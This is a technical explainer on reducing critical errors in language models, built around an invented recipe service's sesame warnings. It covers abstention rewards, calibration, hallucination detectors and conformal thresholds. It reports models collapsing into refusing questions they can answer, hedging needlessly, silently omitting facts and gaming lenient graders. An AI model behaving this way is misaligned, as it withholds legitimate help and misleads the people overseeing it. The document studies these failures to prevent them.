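Developers can build preference pairs automatically. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses a program to detect unsupported statements in a summary, has the model revise the summary, and treats the revision as the preferred text. In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) used a model that writes short programs for medical calculations. They paired each program that gave a wrong result or failed to run with the correct program. Many of the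 errors involved a single coefficient or unit conversion.

Training on about 1,500 such pairs raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on dosage questions by 22.5 percentage points, but average accuracy rose by only 0.95 points, and some categories got worse. Letting a program do the arithmetic had helped much more, raising the average from 33.4% to 54.4%. This further supports not having the model handle critical facts where possible.

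Ming and colleagues weighted pairs of programs by difficulty. A pair has full weight if the model assigns both programs the same likelihood, and a low weight if it assigns one a much higher likelihood, even if that one is wrong. A second loss term pushes the model towards the correct program, but neither term is weighted by the harm an error could do. Severity weights have a precedent in machine translation, where *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) assigned a score to every token in a mistranslated phrase according to whether the error was minor, major or critical.

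### Limiting the error rate

Another option is to set a limit on critical errors and let the training procedure find the weight. The developer trains for quality on the condition that the miss rate m stays at or below a cap c. A standard method adds a term λ(m − c) to the loss, raising λ while the model exceeds the cap and lowering it when the model is within the cap. (This λ is a price for missing warnings, unrelated to the margin above.)

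Measuring m during training is difficult. A cap of ten missing warnings per 100,000 recipes means the model can omit the warning from at most 0.2% of the service's 5,000 sesame recipes. A batch of 1,000 ordinary recipes contains about 50 with sesame, and a model exactly at the cap would omit no warnings in nine batches out of ten. The procedure would keep lowering the penalty for a miss, then raise it sharply after a single one. The service would do better to measure m on a separate set of several thousand sesame recipes.

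Published results for related methods are usually average scores, which provide little evidence about meeting a cap this strict. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) compared ways of training models on two goals at once. When the goals were avoiding hallucinations and being faithful, the small model phi-1.5 scored 0.42 and 0.39 with the paper's MOPO-Lag method, and 0.35 on both with a version of DPO. The differences were not much larger than the reported uncertainty.

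A developer can also limit how much fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities for particular tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses this approach because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Its method finds the tokens whose probabilities differ most between a safety-trained model and its base version, then holds the fine-tuned model closer to the safety-trained one on those tokens. The method kept the success rate of attacks on one benchmark between 5.75% and 9.27%, with about the same task accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning. A recipe service that fine-tunes a model for its house style could similarly hold the allergen line close to that of a model that already writes it well. This preserves existing accuracy but sets no limit on the number of missing warnings.

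### Training on the worst few per cent

A developer who cares most about the most harmful outputs can target them directly in training. The model writes a batch of recipes, a grader ranks them by harm, and training uses only the worst few per cent. This reduces the average harm in that group, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), instead of the average over all recipes.

Model B in the invented service leaves out a sesame warning in 0.5% of its recipes, so a batch of 200 contains one such recipe on average. Training on only the worst 5% of the batch, which is ten recipes, gives the missing warning far more weight than averaging over all 200 would. But the other nine recipes may have nothing seriously wrong with them, and an update based on ten recipes instead of 200 is erratic.

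Grading mistakes also become more damaging. If the grader wrongly marks a safe recipe as containing sesame, the recipe goes into the worst group, and the model learns to give a false warning. If the grader misses the sesame in a recipe that uses halva, that dangerous recipe never enters the group. The service would therefore need larger batches, a grader that uses a reliable ingredient table, and some ordinary training alongside so that the model still learns to write good recipes.

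## Rewarding a model for abstaining when it is unsure

Giving critical facts extra weight helps only when the model can get them right. If a recipe calls for a bottled sauce that the training text barely mentions, extra weight cannot teach the model the sauce's ingredients, and the best output is "unknown". Developers have to train the model to give that output, because the usual training and testing methods favour guessing.

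### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace guessing to pretraining and to the tests that developers use afterwards. A model that has learned the patterns of English spelling can spell a word it has seldom met, but birthdays follow no such pattern, so it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If the date is missing from the training text, a pretrained model that imitates biographies will still produce one, and it will almost always be wrong.

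Facts that appear only once in the training text indicate how many others are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher's notebook contains many species seen exactly once, there are probably many more that the birdwatcher hasn't seen, and the share of one-off sightings estimates the chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays the model is asked for will be new to it. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should then get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

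The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model's probabilities match the training text, which pretraining encourages. It may no longer apply if later training teaches the model to abstain. For a recipe service, the fact that tahini is made from sesame is like a country's capital, which appears so often in the training text that models rarely get it wrong. The ingredients of one supermarket's burger bun are more like most people's birthdays, which appear rarely and follow no pattern.

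Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even there "I don't know" could score below an answer with factual errors. The researchers show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure factual questions.

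| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A developer who goes by accuracy would choose o4-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which put the scoring rule in the question. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong one lose 3 points and "I don't know" earn 0. When the rubric set no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini in accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%. This suggests that its lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining rather than knowing less.

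In February 2026 they ran SimpleQA on four frontier models with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for errors. They also tried a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. When the penalty stated in the question is 0, the model picks the better of its two answers instead. The table shows the average score per question without the precaution, then with it.

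| | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, then 0.61 | 0.43, then 0.52 | 0.46, then 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, then 0.42 | 0.05, then 0.28 | 0.18, then 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, then 0.36 | 0.02, then 0.21 | 0.22, then 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, then 0.34 | 0.07, then 0.14 | 0.14, then 0.17 |

The precaution lowers every model's ordinary accuracy (first column), which would give a developer a reason to leave it out. When the rule was stated, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Stating the rule without the precaution also helped, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

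At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. To score above zero at a penalty of 9, a model has to be right on more than 90% of the questions it answers. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

Newer models have replaced these four, and SimpleQA's questions are much more obscure than questions about most allergens, so the scores don't predict error rates on recipes. But they suggest that a recipe service can't rely on a sentence in the prompt about how bad an error would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, but this matters less for a recipe service, which writes its own prompts.

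### A reward with three outcomes

Developers can use the same scoring rule as a reward in reinforcement learning. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses the penalty. This is the earlier rule for abstaining, without the penalty for an unneeded refusal. At 90% confidence and a penalty of 9, the expected reward for answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for abstaining, so the model should answer when its confidence is above 90% and abstain when it is below. The table shows the results for higher penalties.

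| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Expected reward at 90% confidence | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 99 | 99% | −9.0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 99.8% | −49.1 | −4.0 | 0.50 |

The last row matches the recipe service's error cost for a missing sesame warning. The model should declare a recipe free of sesame only if it is at least 99.8% sure, which is the same as warning whenever the chance of sesame exceeds 0.2%.

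Kalai and colleagues tested no penalty above 9, and higher penalties make the task qualitatively harder. At a penalty of 500, a model that was 99% sure of every answer would score better by refusing every question. The model has to distinguish 99% confidence from 99.8%, which is difficult because both feel like certainty to a reader and training seldom includes enough errors for a model to learn the difference.

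### Training with a penalty of 1

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with this reward and a penalty of 1. They used a common method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Right-or-wrong grading gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same reward, so training doesn't favour either over the other. The three-outcome reward scores "I don't know" higher, so training favours it over the wrong answer.

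They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1-8B, including versions trained with a small penalty or reward for abstaining.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
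| Abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining earns +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Training with three outcomes more than halved the number of wrong answers and increased the number of right ones. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the reward for abstaining should be 0, but this depends on their scoring, which subtracts one point per wrong answer. If the penalty is more than about 1.7 points, the model trained with a positive reward for abstaining scores higher. Neither model is reliable enough for safety-critical facts. The model trained with the recommended reward was right on 74% of the questions it answered. That is acceptable when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, but with a penalty of 9 points, the model would score far below one that always abstains.

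### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of deciding whether to answer, a model can answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the decision to a program. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way with a method called RLCR. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50% confidence, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses only 0.25. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it comes to p². The model therefore gains both from finding better answers and from stating its confidence accurately.

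One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each needed facts from two paragraphs, with one or both of those paragraphs removed from two-thirds of the questions. RLCR reduced the calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, to 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six unfamiliar datasets, however, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, which is about half that of the model trained on correctness alone but far too large for a threshold of 99%.

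The reward also gives a model little incentive to be precise near certainty. A model that states a confidence of q when the true probability is p loses (q − p)² on average, so stating 99.8% when the truth is 99% loses only 0.000064. With the service's penalty of 500 per error, the same mistake would lose about 4 points.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar reward on a small model, Qwen3-4B, which they trained only on mathematics. They measured how often a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. On 100 very hard problems, this figure rose from 71.5% to 90.2%. GPT-5 scored 70.6%, although it solved many more problems. The improvement partly carried over to SimpleQA, where the figure rose from 56.1% to 70.4%, but the model answered only 5.8% of those questions correctly and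 its calibration error was still 0.459.

They also tried a reward that gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. On two mathematics competitions, it raised the ratio of right to wrong answers more, but its calibration was slightly worse. This kind of reward looks more suitable for critical facts, but its advantage has not been tested at a threshold such as 99.8%.

### Adjusting the threshold in the prompt

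A single model could serve several purposes if it followed a confidence threshold in the prompt, such as 99% for a dose and 50% for a simmering time. Wu and colleagues tried to train this by varying the penalty for errors from question to question and stating it each time. The model's refusals barely changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found an explanation in the arithmetic of GRPO, which subtracts a group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model abstains six times and answers wrongly twice. With a penalty of 1, each wrong answer gets an adjusted score of −1.73 and each abstention gets 0.58. A penalty of 500 gives the same scores, because the division cancels the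 penalty. The penalty can affect the scores only in groups that mix right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

Removing the division restores the effect of the penalty, but the largest penalties then dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore shrank all the rewards for a high threshold by a common factor as training went on. Shrinking them together leaves the threshold unchanged. With this method, as the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%.

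The model now followed the instruction, but it still missed the 90% target on average. A larger model came closer, except on obscure facts. Its accuracy on a version of SimpleQA fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points. Training covered targets up to 90% and testing covered targets up to 95%, so the method is untested at 99% or 99.8%. He and colleagues also noticed that their RLCR model gave confidence scores only in steps of 0.1, which is too coarse for a program to apply a 99.8% threshold.

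### Reasoning models

AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of whether models decline questions they can't answer, found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Damani and colleagues cite it among the evidence that reasoning models are often less calibrated and hallucinate more, especially when the reward depends only on correctness. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in long answers. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had hallucination rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than comparable models without reasoning training.

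Later results suggest that how a model is rewarded matters more than whether it reasons before answering. RLCR models also reason before they answer, and their calibration improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are both reasoning models, yet GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions and o4-mini on 2.6%. However, the four frontier models that scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 were also reasoning models, so overconfidence had decreased by early 2026 but not disappeared.

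### From single answers to whole recipes

If a model abstains from a whole recipe because one ingredient is doubtful, the user loses the rest of the recipe too. Suppose a recipe needs a decision on each of the nine major US allergens, and the model is 99.5% sure of each. Each decision clears a 99% threshold, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all nine are right is only 95.6%. A model that applied the threshold to the whole recipe would therefore refuse to write it.

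The service can instead reward the model separately for each critical fact. The model writes the recipe, fills in a fixed allergen line, and may mark an allergen "unknown". The rewards for sesame might look like this, with an invented penalty of 0.3 for making a cook look up the ingredient.

| Allergen line | Recipe has sesame | Recipe has no sesame |
|---|---|---|
| Lists sesame | 0 | −1 |
| Marks sesame "unknown" | −0.3 | −0.3 |
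| Does not mention sesame | −500 | 0 |

With these rewards, the model should list sesame if its probability is above 70%, leave it out if it is below 0.06%, and mark it "unknown" in between. If looking up the ingredient were as bad as a false warning, the model should never use "unknown", because even an unneeded warning would be no worse. Abstaining is more useful for a dosing interval, which has no safe default.

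The remaining difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which words earned or lost the reward. If a well-written recipe has a false allergen line, a single score for the whole text encourages both. In Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, a language model splits a text into separate facts and records which words state each one, and a checker compares each fact with the evidence. The words then receive a score of

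(1 − w)A + w·r·|A|

where A is the score for the whole text, r runs from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported), and w is the reliability of the checker's verdict. Suppose a recipe scores 1 overall, but its allergen line is false (r = −1) and the verdict has a reliability of 0.8. The words in the allergen line get 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training discourages them while still encouraging the rest of the recipe.

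To estimate how reliable a verdict is, the method removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and runs the checker again. If the verdict on "contains sesame" stays the same after tahini is removed from the ingredients, the checker probably wasn't using them. Xie and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way, and it averaged 25.4 on four tests of factual accuracy. Spreading each score over the whole sentence reduced the average to 24.4, as did trusting every verdict equally. The gains are modest, and the method applied the scores to the model's reasoning, not to finished text. It also doesn't weight errors by harm, so a recipe service would have to set its own penalties.

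When a model leaves out a warning, there are no specific words for training to penalise. A fixed slot for each allergen solves this, because the model has to write something in it, even if only "no", and training can penalise that word.

When no checker can judge the individual facts, developers can train a model's confidence in each claim using only the final result. Wu and colleagues had the model rate each step of a mathematical solution and compared two ways of combining the ratings. Multiplying them can hide overconfidence in individual steps, since ten steps rated 80% give a total of only 11%. Using the lowest rating pushes the model to identify the weakest step, and this method distinguished right from wrong steps better (78.8% against 74.1% on the same pairwise measure). A recipe service needs this less, because an ingredient table can check each allergen directly.

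### Why rare facts give a noisy signal

A training batch of 200 Model B recipes has one missing sesame warning on average, but 37% of such batches have none. In those batches, the only sesame errors are false warnings, so training pushes the model to warn less. The next batch may have two missing warnings and lose 1,000 points.

With GRPO, if the model writes eight versions of a halva recipe and omits the sesame warning from all of them, each gets the same penalty for the omission. None scores above average on that fact, so the model learns nothing from the penalty. The service first has to fine-tune the model on examples with the correct warning or "unknown", so that some of the eight versions differ. Oversampling sesame recipes also helps.

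*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives a small example of how unstable such training can be. A model trained only on outcomes lost a high-risk case in one of three training runs, while a model trained with finer credit assignment kept it in all three. The test set had only two high-risk cases, so the result illustrates the instability but doesn't establish that finer credit assignment fixes it.

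### Refusing everything

A model can avoid every penalty by never answering. Wei and colleagues compared their method with an older one, R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to write "I don't know" for questions it can't answer. After this training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems and solved 2.4% of them. Without this training, the model solved 83.0%.

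Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that the three-outcome reward can cause the same collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions for which answering everything would lose points on average, then tested it on 500 other questions. When forced to answer these, the model was right 94% to 97% of the time, yet within ten training steps its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, that probability stayed at 1.000.

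Learning to refuse hard questions made the model refuse easy ones too. This is hard to reverse because the gradient from the reward is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when s is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when s is 0.001. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but its gradient contains the same factor, so it also shrinks as s approaches zero. A 7-billion-parameter model did recover, but only after more than 6,000 training steps.

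The collapse is easy to miss in the average reward, which rises from a negative number towards zero and so looks like progress. Developers therefore need to track how often the model answers questions they know it can answer. The risk of collapse is greatest when the penalty is large. At a penalty of 500, a model that answers every question loses points overall unless it is right more than 99.8% of the time, so almost any realistic training set meets one of the conditions for collapse.

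GRPO can also produce the opposite error. Once the model rarely answers, a group usually contains at most one answer, and dividing by the standard deviation gives every penalty the same effect as a penalty of 1. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, even if the developer set the penalty at 500. TruthRL avoided this because its penalty was already 1.

Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, as RLCR does, and applying the threshold only when the system is in use. They also advise giving correctness more weight than calibration. If the reward covered calibration alone, a model could raise its score on hard questions by answering wrongly and reporting low confidence. With their version, the share of questions the small model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43%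 to 69%. This is the safer design for a recipe service, provided the confidence score is fine-grained enough for the service's threshold.

### Hedging, omitting and fooling the grader

If abstaining carries no penalty, a model can attach "may contain sesame" to every recipe. A lenient grader makes this worse by counting vague sentences as correct, which is why Che and colleagues limit their claims to grading by a program. Such hedging can be detected as a rising share of "unknown" and "may contain" on recipes whose ingredients are completely known. A small penalty for each hedge, such as the 0.3 above, discourages it. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a related approach to long answers, checking each claim separately and penalising text with low information density.

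Silent omission is more dangerous because nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing. Chen and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model only for the share of its claims that were true, it wrote shorter, less detailed answers. A recipe with no allergen line would score perfectly under that reward if its other claims were true. They added a reward for detail, log(1 + F), where F is the number of true claims, and another for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's. The hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests, and the answers contained 23% more true facts.

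Rewarding general detail does little to keep a sesame warning in a recipe. When a recipe has 20 true claims, dropping one lowers log(1 + F) by only 0.05, and the model can recover that by adding a true remark about noodles. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to what a recipe service needs because it rewards covering a checklist of facts as well as being truthful. But the reward is based on facts that the original model already expresses correctly, so the checklist could also omit facts the model hasn't learned. A recipe service should build the checklist from its ingredient table and count a blank slot as a missing warning. It can detect omissions by comparing the number of required allergens with the number stated, before and after training.

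A model can also learn to exploit mistakes in the grader. Chen and colleagues asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was. It described him as an immigration attorney, noted that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for truth and detail but barely addressed the question. Similarly, a recipe's allergen line might name all nine allergens, which would satisfy a grader that only searches for the word "sesame".

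In this kind of failure, the score used in training rises while an independent check stays flat. Chen and colleagues trained with a fast version of their fact-checking program and evaluated with the original, which guards against some of the fast version's quirks but not against errors that both share. Wei and colleagues got similar results with three different language models as judges. For allergens, the service can do better by having a person compare a sample of finished recipes, including ones the training grader passed, with their actual ingredients.

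## Flagging doubtful facts and limiting false alarms

Even a model trained to write "unknown" when it is unsure will state some wrong facts. Flagging a fact, which means marking it for the reader or a reviewer to check, can catch some of these errors before they do harm. The recipe service needs a confidence score for each critical fact and a threshold for deciding when to flag it. Choosing the threshold is harder than the earlier formula suggests, because readers who see too many false warnings may stop acting on the true ones.

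### Where a confidence score comes from

The easiest signal of doubt to obtain is the probability the model gave to each word it wrote. A program can read these probabilities as the text appears, with almost no extra computation, although some companies that sell access to a model withhold them. Perplexity measures how unlikely the chosen words were, and entropy measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the alternatives. In free prose, both measures combine doubt about facts with doubt about wording, such as whether to call noodles "silky" or "glossy".

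Comparing repeated samples avoids this problem because it depends on meaning instead of wording. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and descriptions of scientific and geographical topics. Each model answered each prompt once, then ten more times. A language model split the original answer into separate claims, and a smaller program estimated the probability that each of the ten other answers supported each claim. A claim's confidence is the average of those estimates. For example, if three samples support "contains sesame" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the confidence is 0.6.

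The usual measure of such a score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong claim gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The best methods that Bouchard and colleagues tested reached 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and the topic, and the simple average described above was always within 0.01 of the best. Scoring whole sentences worked less well, reaching at most 0.72. Checking an answer with 25 claims against ten extra answers takes 250 comparisons, but the researchers found almost no benefit beyond five extra answers.

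A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence in each claim as a number, which adds only a few words to the output. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, this stated confidence was less accurate than agreement between samples. But Lei and colleagues found that on short questions, stated confidence and token probabilities helped, while agreement barely did. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two models did better than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than random guesses with suitably low confidence. Results on medical images were poorer. In *HalluCXR* (2026), Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was 100% in 89% of its responses about chest X-rays, and 73.6% of those responses contained hallucinations. GPT-5.1 was also poorly calibrated, with an average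 gap of 0.41 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Training can improve stated confidence, as it did in the abstention experiments. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) extends this kind of training to long answers by having the model list its claims and give each one a probability before it writes the answer.

The remaining source is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing each word. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label such details in about 25,000 answers as supported or unsupported. The probe learned to predict these labels, with words inside the details weighted ten times as heavily as other words. It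 runs while the model writes and adds almost no computation. But the developer needs access to the activations, and the labelling is expensive.

The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model. Semantic entropy, a version of the sampling method, groups samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Training the adapted probe also updates a small set of parameters added to the language model.

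| Signal | Long factual answers | Long health answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Adapted probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Every signal works better on short answers, which is another reason to give each recipe a fixed slot for each allergen, such as "Sesame: yes or no". A program can then read the probability of "yes" directly, without having to separate it from the model's choice of wording.

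### Confident errors and rare errors

Most of these signals detect uncertainty, so they miss errors that the model makes confidently. A model that doesn't connect tahini with sesame will leave sesame out of all ten samples, so the samples will agree perfectly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods on two models and found that the methods mostly measure expressed uncertainty, scoring answers such as "I don't know" as more suspect than confident mistakes. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) describes a medical model that repeated wrong answers so consistently that an agreement method rated them as safer than the right ones.

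Probes do better here, but they can miss some kinds of errors. On another model in the endoscopy benchmark, a method that read internal activations scored 0.80, while methods without that access scored between 0.46 and 0.56. However, Obeso and colleagues' probes are designed to detect invented details, and the researchers acknowledge that many errors instead connect real things wrongly. For example, "this tahini dressing is sesame-free" names two real foods but gets the relation between them wrong.

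None of the four sources can score a sentence the model never wrote. Sampling can partly make up for this if the service compares the allergen slots across samples. If the sesame slot is "no" in the published recipe but "yes" in two of ten samples, the service has grounds for a flag. Ten samples are still far too few to estimate a probability near 0.2%, because the smallest nonzero share they can produce is 10%.

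A service should also be careful about deleting low-confidence claims. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims in one model's biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. In a recipe, the same procedure could delete a correct sesame warning because the model was unsure of it.

When errors are rare, a detector can score well overall and still be hard to use. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers on activations to find the exact word where a hallucination begins. Such words made up 2.4% of one test set. The classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.9, but the most precise version was right about only 54% of the words it flagged and found 23% of the hallucinations. The results also suggest a way to detect hallucinations without access to a commercial model's activations. A second, open model can read the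 finished text, and a probe on that model did as well as or better than a probe on the model that wrote it.

Obeso and colleagues' best probes caught about 70% of invented details in long answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones. Suppose the recipe service had an equally accurate detector for missing sesame warnings. Model B omits the warning from 500 recipes a month. The detector would flag 350 of those and 9,950 of the other 99,500, so only about one flag in 29 would be right.

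### Calibration near 0.2%

If a missing warning is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the service should warn whenever the chance of sesame exceeds 0.2%. The usual check of whether the model's probabilities are well calibrated averages over all recipes, so an error near that threshold hardly affects the result.

Suppose the model gives a 0.1% chance of sesame to 10,000 recipes, of which 1% actually contain it, and is perfectly calibrated on the other 90,000. Its probabilities are wrong by 0.9 percentage points on a tenth of the recipes, so its average calibration error is 0.0009, less than a thirtieth of the 0.03 achieved in the abstention experiments. The service would still omit the warning from the 100 recipes in that group that contain sesame, because 0.1% is below its threshold.

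Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) includes an artificial example with two equally common groups of forecasts whose tail probabilities were distorted in opposite directions. Checks on the whole set could look good even though the forecasts beyond the threshold were wrong. In the paper's experiments, some corrections made calibration worse when very few labelled cases lay beyond the threshold, even where the original probabilities had been right.

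Empirical Thresholding, described earlier, avoids the problem by setting a cut-off from labelled examples. Conformal risk control does the same and adds a guarantee about future recipes.

### Setting the threshold from labelled recipes

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing a threshold so that the average loss on a new case stays below a chosen limit. Suppose the service wants to keep to the earlier cap of ten missing warnings a month, or 0.2% of its sesame recipes. (This limit is the share of sesame recipes left without a warning. It only happens to equal the 0.2% probability at which warning becomes worthwhile.)

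The service collects n recipes that people have confirmed contain sesame and runs its model on them. For each possible threshold, it counts m, the number that would get no warning. It then chooses the highest threshold for which

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.002.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next recipe as a miss in advance. If that recipe comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 recipes in the combined set, so its chance of being missed is at most the figure on the left. Here is an invented example with 999 labelled sesame recipes.

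| Warn if the score exceeds | Missed out of 999 | (m + 1)/(n + 1) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1.0% | No |
| 0.3% | 3 | 0.4% | No |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.2% | Yes |
| 0.03% | 0 | 0.1% | Yes |

The service would choose a threshold of 0.1%, since a lower one would add false warnings and isn't needed to meet the limit. The scores don't have to be true probabilities, but the service needs at least 499 labelled sesame recipes. With fewer, the left side of the inequality exceeds 0.2% even if the model misses none of them. If the scores are useless, the rule can still meet its limit by warning on everything.

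The guarantee holds on average over many sets of labelled recipes, so one unlucky set can lead to a threshold that misses too many. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

Developers can instead ask for a limit that holds with a stated probability. *IntroConformal* (2026) does this for false claims about images. It uses a general-purpose safety margin called a Hoeffding bound, and sets both the limit on the share of false claims and the chance of exceeding that limit at 10%. The choice of bound matters a great deal for rare errors. At a limit of 0.2%, the Hoeffding bound would require about 288,000 labelled recipes without a miss, while an exact calculation for yes-or-no errors would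 require about 1,150.

All these guarantees assume that future recipes resemble the labelled ones. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the condition as exchangeability, which means that shuffling the labelled and future cases together would not change the probabilities. If a recipe service's labelled recipes are mostly hummus and noodles, and it then publishes a series on Middle Eastern sweets, the model may miss halva far more often than the limit allows. The same can happen when a bakery adds sesame to its buns. The service would have to label a fresh sample whenever its recipes, ingredients or model changed. Even without such a change, the model could miss every recipe with halva if halva were rare enough, because the limit covers all sesame recipes together.

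The method also requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the method can fail by almost any amount. A count of missing warnings meets the condition because a lower threshold can only add warnings. Harm to readers might not meet it if the extra warnings lead them to ignore the true ones.

### When more warnings do more harm

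Suppose the invented service can run its model at three thresholds on its 5,000 sesame recipes and 95,000 others. The sparing setting gives the same results as Model A.

| Setting | Missing warnings | False warnings | Cost if readers heed every warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing | 100 | 950 | 50,950 |
| Cautious | 10 | 9,500 | 14,500 |
| Very cautious | 0 | 57,000 | 57,000 |

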